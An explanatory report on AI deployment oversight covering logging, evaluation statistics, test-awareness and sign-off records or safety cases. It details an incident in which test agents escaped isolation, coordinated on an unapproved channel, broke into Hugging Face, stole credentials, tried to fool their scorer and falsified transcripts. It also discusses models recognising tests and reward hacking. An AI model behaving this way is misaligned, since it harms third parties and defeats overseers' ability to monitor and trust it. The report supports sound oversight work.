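A complete log is of little use if nobody can search it. Each entry needs a run identifier and a timestamp, though Pustozerova and colleagues warn that clocks on different machines may show different times. Much of the log's value also depends on having a reviewer with the authority to stop the system in time, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

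### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested all of these properties. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

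*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a channel OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. OpenAI couldn't have made this comparison without a record of which agent had which task.

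Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in. But when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own model on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing the evidence each of them had.

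OpenAI had received warnings well before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message channel and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no wider response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym run and to the agents' message channel | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
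| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the message channel | Cybersecurity test runs resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and informed Hugging Face |

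The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so the records existed and people were reading them. The failure came afterwards, when the people who saw the evidence either decided not to act or didn't convey its significance to those in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

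OpenAI has since changed its rules for alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour who can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This may be the most important change, because in June the run continued by default.

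OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, partly because the new monitoring covers research runs, whereas the old monitoring focused on coding agents that staff used internally. But OpenAI made this assessment after learning what the agents had done, and an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the run.

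#### What the transcripts could and couldn't show

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so they couldn't rerun it and learned almost everything about its behaviour from records.

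The investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the shared channel and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the channel's activity. However, most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimate they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Any team with two overlapping records can use this method, though 100 messages give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 92%, most samples of 100 will give a figure between about 87% and 97%. The investigators also found that the agents had shared some files through outside services, which the main message record didn't cover.

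Agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and that difference would be a reason to keep more than one log.

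The transcripts were also hard to search. They had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Saving a timestamp with each action as it happened would have taken almost no extra work.

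The choice of transcripts also mattered, because a search for known signs of trouble tends to miss agents that did something nobody thought to search for. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected more simply, by looking for contact with the message channel. They then significantly revised their report.

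Even with all these records, the two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Records of actions are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it, and here the agents' written reasoning didn't resolve the disagreement.

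The independent investigation also had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the period, which ended on 13 July, so the investigators didn't examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also didn't check OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note this.

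### What logging costs, and how to limit it

Storage is probably the smallest cost for a system that works mainly in text. Many of the transcripts in the incident ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At five million tokens each and about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Audio, video and continuous hospital readings need far more space, so a hospital might save the sepsis alarm's readings at full detail only around each page and each missed case.

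Reading the logs costs much more. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered their work on the messages and some experiments. They needed AI agents to do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A team that relies on AI reviewers should set aside time for people to check their work, and should preferably use a different model from the one under review.

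Logs also create privacy and security risks. The hiring screener's log contains people's work histories, the sepsis alarm's contains medical data, and the coding agent's may contain every password the agent used. The experts who advised Pustozerova and colleagues worried that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face analysed its logs with a model running on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials in them never left its systems.

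The usual first remedy is redaction, preferably before the entry is stored. The software can replace each password with a fingerprint made with a secret key, so an investigator can see that the same password appears in two entries without being able to read it. But redaction can remove evidence. Leaving age and ethnic group out of a hiring log protects applicants but makes it harder to check whether the screener treats groups differently, so the vendor might store those details separately under tighter control.

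Tiered access avoids some of this loss by letting some people see more than others. In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations, with some of the other passages paraphrased. For the coding agent, most engineers might see only the commands and results, while a few investigators could open the full contents. The system would record each time they did.

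Retention limits reduce how much a thief can steal and how long personal data remains exposed, but the right period is hard to choose. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs it covers. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that this may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually, because the early entries could be deleted before anyone notices. One compromise is to delete full contents after a few months and keep versions, actions, approvals and fingerprints for longer. When something goes wrong, the team should suspend deletion immediately. Responders at OpenAI effectively did this on 5 July when they preserved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding it.

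## Which evaluations should come first, and how much can they prove?

Transcripts show what happened in a test, but the team still has to choose the test. Public benchmarks are the easy choice because someone else has already written the tasks and the grader, but their scores usually have no clear link to any particular harm the approver has to decide about.

### From a harm to a test

A first evaluation is more useful if it starts from the harm. The team names the harm, traces the steps that lead to it, picks a step that a test can measure, and sets the threshold before anyone sees a result. This method is based on reasoning, since nobody seems to have compared ways of choosing a first evaluation.

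For the coding agent, the harm might be that a customer permanently loses data. For this to happen, the agent has to get a task in which deleting something looks helpful, then issue a command that would destroy data the customer needs. The permission system and the human approver both have to let the command through, and the customer has to have no usable backup.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, divides the expected loss in a similar way:

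expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Each factor needs its own evidence, so a low failure rate can't make up for untested safeguards. The factors describe a configured system, meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, because a model that behaves well alone may overstep once it has tools. Nobody has validated the framework yet. Srivastava also points out that harm can occur without any failure, when a system works as intended or someone misuses it.

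The destructive command looks like the best step to test first. Every loss of this kind involves it, software can detect it in a transcript, and the company doesn't know how often the agent issues it. Engineers could give the agent clean-up tasks on sealed copies of a server where valuable data looks unused. They would count a run as a failure if the agent issued the command, even if the permission system then blocked it.

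For the sepsis alarm, the weak step may be the nurses' response. Suppose the alarm pages a nurse for 80% of sepsis cases, but nurses respond in time to only half of those pages. The hospital then treats 40% of cases in time. Improving the software from 80% to 90% would raise that to 45%, while getting nurses to respond in time to three-quarters of the pages would raise it to 60%. A team that tested only the software would not learn that improving the nurses' response helps more.

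The threshold should state how many runs the team will do, what counts as a failure, and what happens if a run fails. For tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publicly registering in advance the harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule.

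### Four kinds of test

The step that the team picks largely determines the kind of test it needs.

| What the test examines | Example for the coding agent | Claim a good result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Experts try to get the agent to break out of a sealed network | The agent can't do this, even with skilled help | Whether better prompts or tools would succeed |
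| Behaviour | The agent does ordinary clean-up tasks among valuable files | The agent rarely does this under these conditions | What it does under other conditions |
| Safeguards | Engineers send destructive commands to the permission system | The system stops nearly all commands like these | How often the agent issues such commands, and in what form |
| People using the system in its setting | Administrators review the agent's plans on a normal working day | People notice bad plans and stop them | Rare events, and habits that change over months |

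It makes sense to run a capability test first when a negative result would make other tests less necessary. If the agent can't break into other companies' networks, the company has less need to ask how often it would try. But the company already knows that the agent can delete files, so testing for that would waste time. For that risk, the company needs evidence about the agent's behaviour and the safeguards.

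### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team runs its test 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, though the true rate may be far lower, even zero. At a 1% rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

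| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

The number of test runs needed soon becomes impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program meets a target of one failure in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. For ordinary programs, it suggests using logic to prove most of the program correct and sampling only the rest. Proving most of a large language model correct isn't realistic, but this approach can work for the software around one. If the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, and the agent can't get another account's password, the company doesn't need 30,000 runs to show that the backups are safe from the agent.

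Testing two steps separately also saves many runs. Suppose the agent issues no destructive commands in 300 runs, and the permission system blocks all 300 destructive commands that engineers send it. We can then be 95% confident that the agent issues destructive commands in less than about 1% of runs, and equally confident that the permission system misses less than about 1% of them. Multiplying these bounds puts the chance of a destructive command getting through below about 1 in 10,000, using 600 runs instead of the 30,000 needed to test both steps together. Since either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%, but about 370 runs of each test would raise it to 95%. The engineers' commands must also resemble the agent's own. If the agent describes a deletion as routine maintenance, it may get past a check that stopped every test command.

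The rarer a failure is, the less a clean result should reassure anyone. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. A model with half that harm rate would do so 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two models. In the earlier example of the team deciding whether to release, release would make sense only if this ratio were below 0.72, so the team would still hold the system after 520 clean runs. If both harm rates were ten times higher, the ratio would be 0.07 and the same clean result would be strong evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

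One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need roughly 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. If the team fixes the fault, it has a new system and should start the count again, preferably with new tasks. If it starts again without fixing anything, it will eventually get 300 clean runs by chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of completing 300 clean runs at least once in ten attempts.

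A team that fixes each fault as it appears may care more about the faults it hasn't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checking. The basic method assumes that the team draws test tasks at random from the work the system will do after release. An extension allows for a different mix of test tasks if the team knows how that mix differs from the work after release.

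### When 300 runs count for fewer

Testers often get to 300 runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so repeats add less information than new tasks would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9, so the 300 runs count as about 158 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the repeats always come out the same, the 300 runs count as only 30 and the bound is about 10%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough guide and prefers to model the correlation itself.

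The same mistake is easy to make with human testers. An expert who sends the agent a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has carried out one trial. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first expert learned.

Unrepresentative tasks are a worse problem, because more runs don't fix it. If all the agent's failures happen on old Windows servers and the test has none, even a million clean runs would not measure the failure rate on those servers. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. The best remedy is to draw tasks at random from real work. If one kind of task is especially dangerous, the team should bound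 its failure rate separately, which takes another 300 clean runs on that kind of task for a 1% bound.

### Faulty test items

The arithmetic also assumes that the grader is right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that software engineers had already screened for errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models didn't reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution; one required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem didn't ask for. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

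Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer might have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had also seen the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower the score, which matters more when an approver is relying on an agent's inability to do something. Memorised answers raise it, which matters more when the approver is relying on the agent's competence. Because both errors affect the same score, nobody can simply correct the total.

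OpenAI's main remedy is to have experts write new tasks privately, which is expensive. A small team can at least test the grader with a correct solution in an unusual form and a wrong one that looks right, to see whether it scores both properly. The team should also check some passes by hand. OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so its figure doesn't give the error rate for the whole set, and undeserved passes are easy to miss, as with the airline test.

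### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 300 clean runs will make it look safer than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors, so models released since may do better still.

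The evidence is mixed on whether a model that can recognise a test will act differently in one. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to its prompts telling models that they were in an evaluation, and measured bias fell in almost all the models. The paper describes this as partly reassuring, because the note would have made no difference if the models had already assumed they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

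Searching transcripts for remarks about being in a test probably misses most cases in which a model recognizes one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of all six open-weight models they examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

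The best remedy is to make the test resemble real work and then check whether it does. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does this by comparing test runs with real coding-agent sessions by staff at the UK AI Security Institute. If real tasks look just as much like tests to the model, it will probably be equally suspicious after release, and the test is still a fair guide. *EvalDetectBench* recommends reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Its method relies on asking the model whether it is being tested, though, and nobody has shown that models answer honestly.

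### Weak elicitation

A clean result can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough at elicitation, which is drawing out what a system can do through better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. *EvalDetectBench* found that a fixed set of questions chosen for one model could understate, by up to eight percentage points, another model's ability to recognise tests.

Kaur's remedy is a positive control, a model that testers already know has the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the testers' procedure gives a positive result in 90% of attempts on such a model and 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. A single negative result is then nine times as likely from the acceptable model as from the control. With the 1-in-1,000 benchmark above, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the procedure gives a positive result 90% of the time on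 both models, a negative result does nothing to distinguish them. A positive control can still mislead if the new model recognises the test and holds back.

The company behind the coding agent could make its own control by instructing a copy of the agent to delete files carelessly. If the test doesn't catch the careless copy, the 300 clean runs with the real agent are very weak evidence that the agent is careful with files.

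Elicitation takes time, and outside evaluators often don't get enough. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. According to the disclosure standard it used, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

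### Test conditions unlike real use

Evaluators are cautious about how far their results carry over. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in 2026 that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Both still seem to see some value in testing. Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety.

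If an earlier version is already in use, its logs can make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast and compared it with real traffic after release. In these simulations, the new models' apparent awareness of being tested was close to its level in real use.

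The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the two, the method was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers had also registered a prediction that their method would beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. On average it didn't, and readers can see this because the prediction was registered.

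Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. This seriously limits the method for the coding agent, which does nearly everything through tools, and the main forecasts left out traffic from OpenAI's own coding product. The method also needs earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats, but a company with an unusual product may have nothing comparable until its first pilot, which is another reason to have logging ready by then.

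Replaying conversations can't show what people will do with the output. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation describe the deployment setting before it chooses tests. Managers, users and the people a system affects would say what matters to them. The team would turn these concerns into things it can observe, trace how the system might affect each one, and separate what it can test on a computer from what it has to watch in real use.

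Their example is a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. The staff are short of time and have started to trust the top of the list by default. A bias test on the rankings wouldn't detect this, because the problem lies in how people use the list. The operator needs to know how often and in which direction staff overrule the ranking, whether anyone records it when they do, and whether they read the software's summary before the application itself. For the hiring screener, the same exercise would probably point to a different question, such as whether rejected applicants can get a person to look again.

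The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues haven't yet shown that their process leads to better decisions. They also acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills or up-to-date documents it requires. But a short version of the process takes little effort. In an afternoon, a hospital could ask night nurses what they do when the sepsis alarm goes off for the fourth time in an hour, which no test on past patient records could reveal.

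## What must a sign-off record contain to count as evidence?

After a hospital has tested its sepsis alarm and questioned its night nurses, it still has to decide whether to switch the alarm on. If the alarm later misses a patient who dies, investigators will need to know what the clinical lead knew when she approved it. A form with only her name, a date and a ticked box would not show this.

A stranger should be able to work out from a sign-off record what someone approved, why, and whether the approval still holds. For decades, aviation regulators have had to decide what counts as evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that their software rules distinguish adequate evidence from evidence that merely exists. Adequate evidence demonstrates the claimed property under the conditions the claim covers, and it holds up under review by someone who didn't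 produce it. Zietsman uses these rules to promote his own framework for AI documents, but the distinction is useful without it.

### What goes into the record

For the coding agent, a record might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Agent 4.2, with fingerprints of the model weights, instruction set 17 and the permission rules |
| Permitted use | Maintenance of business software, only on servers with a tested backup |
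| Criteria set beforehand | No destructive command in 300 clean-up tasks; the permission system blocks all 300 test commands; fixed on 2 March |
| Evidence | Test reports 31 and 34 with their transcripts, run on agent 4.2 from 16 to 27 March |
| Known gaps | No tests on old Windows servers, and none lasting over eight hours |
| Dissent | The head of customer support wanted a person to approve every deletion; the approver's reply is attached |
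| Residual risk | At most one customer losing data every five years, if the assumptions in the safety case hold |
| Conditions | A person approves any deletion over 1 GB; an engineer reviews blocked commands daily |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |
| Approver | The chief technology officer, who can refuse the release or revoke it |

The permitted use needs careful thought. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, while a boundary that is too large makes the designer answer for things it can't control. The company relies on the customer's backup but doesn't run it, so the record above allows the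 agent only on servers with a tested backup. Engineers also usually assume that people will use the system as intended. If the approver hasn't considered an attacker taking over the agent, the record should list that under known gaps.

"Approved for release" is also too vague, because it leaves out how the model will be released. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a developer can deploy a model by offering access through its own servers or by publishing the weights. The developer can later withdraw access through its servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

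A sign-off record needs to list known gaps separately from residual risk, because nobody has examined the gaps. If the record combines the two, an approver may take the lack of tests on old Windows servers as a sign that the risk there is low.

Dissent should appear in the objector's own words, with the approver's reply. An empty entry could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked. The approver can avoid this ambiguity by naming the people she consulted.

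*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a signed certificate that states the conditions of approval in a form software can check, along with the scope, the expiry date and whether anyone has revoked the approval. The coding company could have its release tool suspend the agent whenever a day passes without a review of blocked commands. This is more reliable than expecting someone to remember, though the tool can only confirm that an engineer opened the review, not that he read it properly.

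An expiry date alone isn't enough, because the system may change the day after the signature. Zietsman describes how the aviation standard DO-330 handles changes to the software tools that engineers use for certification. If a tool changes, they must requalify it and analyse the change to find out which of the old evidence still applies. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. Even a small change matters if it affects the link between the evidence and the claim. For the coding agent, editing one line of the permission rules could invalidate more evidence than redesigning the whole customer interface.

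The approver needs the power to refuse and enough time to use it. If she gets the record the evening before an advertised launch, her signature is weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Criteria first, signature last

It makes sense to treat the sign-off record as two documents, a short one that fixes the criteria before testing and a longer one that someone signs afterwards.

A defective agent is less likely to get through if the team names the deciding test before seeing the results. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of passing each of five reasonable tests. If the team names the test beforehand, the agent gets through 20% of the time. If the team runs all five and then chooses which one counts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the results are independent. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because there is a decent argument for each of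 the five tests.

The usual objection to setting criteria early is that they go out of date, and two reports about OpenAI support it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that staff who tried out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework, which largely dated from 2023, as its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

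Criteria go out of date, and a team that released every system that met them would release some bad ones. The team should therefore treat the criteria as a minimum. A system that fails them should not be released, but approvers should still be free to reject one that passes. OpenAI's decision to pause access fits this approach, because staff acted on a failure that no existing test covered.

Criteria can also be too strict. Suppose the coding agent fails three of its 300 runs, and the transcripts show that in all three it deleted an empty folder, as the task required. The definition of a destructive command was too broad, and these failures should not hold up the release. The team should correct the definition, leave the original result in the record and run the test again on new tasks.

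Under a reasonable rule, anyone could propose stricter criteria at any time, but loosening them would require a dated amendment, a stated reason and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch. This would slow some releases, but a regulator could see from the amendments whether a team had loosened its criteria before every launch.

### A safety case for the coding agent

Even with all these items, a record may not show how the evidence supports the decision. A safety case sets out the argument that connects the two. A small one for the coding agent could have four steps.

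**Claim.** The agent will carry out 200,000 clean-up tasks in its first year, on servers with tested backups. The company claims that it should expect fewer than one permanent loss of customer data in that time.

**Argument.** A permanent loss happens only if the agent issues a destructive command, the permission system lets it through, and the customer can't restore the backup. The company leaves its human approvers out of the argument because it hasn't measured how carefully they read.

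**Evidence.** The agent issued no destructive commands in 300 test runs, the permission system blocked 300 out of 300, and engineers restored 300 backups out of 300. Each result gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The expected number of losses is therefore below

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year,

which is one every five years. The combined confidence in the three bounds is 85%, and about 410 tests of each kind would raise it to 95%.

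**Doubts.** The most serious doubt is that the agent might delete the backup along with the data, which would raise the bound from 0.2 losses a year to 20. To address this, the company can keep backups under an account the agent can't use and have engineers try to reach them from the agent's account. Customers' servers may also differ from the test servers. The company can't settle that doubt before release, so it limits the agent to 2,000 tasks in the first month and reads the logs. This limit becomes a condition in the sign-off record.

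Writing the argument out also makes updates easier. If the company installs a new model, the 300 restored backups still count as evidence, but the test runs don't. If the new model is better at breaking in, the check that the agent can't reach the backups no longer counts either.

Some critics doubt that the method works for the most capable systems. Long argues that applying it to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to proceed, so that companies continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval". He also objects that blocking dangerous deployments does not prevent the theft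 of a model that the company never deploys.

Westover's argument is strongest for the coding agent, whose safety case depends heavily on the agent being unable to reach the backups. For an agent that can break into other accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the company would have to base its case on the agent's intentions or on containment, and the evidence for either is much weaker. The sepsis alarm's safety case doesn't have this problem because the alarm can't break into anything.

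### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

Safety cases have turned into stamps of approval before. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot pipe. This hazard had been in the aircraft's design for decades, and its safety case should have caught it.

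BAE Systems had drawn up that safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years before the fire. Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

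Most of Haddon-Cave's remedies aimed to make safety cases shorter and more honest. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" meant that the work should closely involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and not be left to an outside contractor. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness.

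It is hard to tell how much the new name would help, because a team under pressure can write a complacent risk case too. Requiring a short document seems more useful. If the first page had shown that over 40% of the hazards were still open, the officials would have found it much harder to sign. The coding company could likewise put the known gaps and the number of unanswered doubts directly above the signature. The hospital could ask the nurses who will work with the sepsis alarm to write the first draft of its hazards.

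### How frontier developers approve releases

By late 2026, the largest AI developers had adopted parts of this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compares set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

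OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into three stages: sandboxed research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them, but "may" leaves open how many decisions get this second look. According to the 2025 comparison in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind's corporate councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

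#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Sign-off at release may come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

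OpenAI's guidelines include several items that belong in a good sign-off record. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists dissents, a complete account of residual risk, and the ability to pause a run or roll it back. OpenAI links dissent to pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This lets staff object without having to oppose the project. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in the Indian Express, adds that OpenAI recommends thresholds that block a run if the model recognises too many tests, and transcript storage that nobody can overwrite. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

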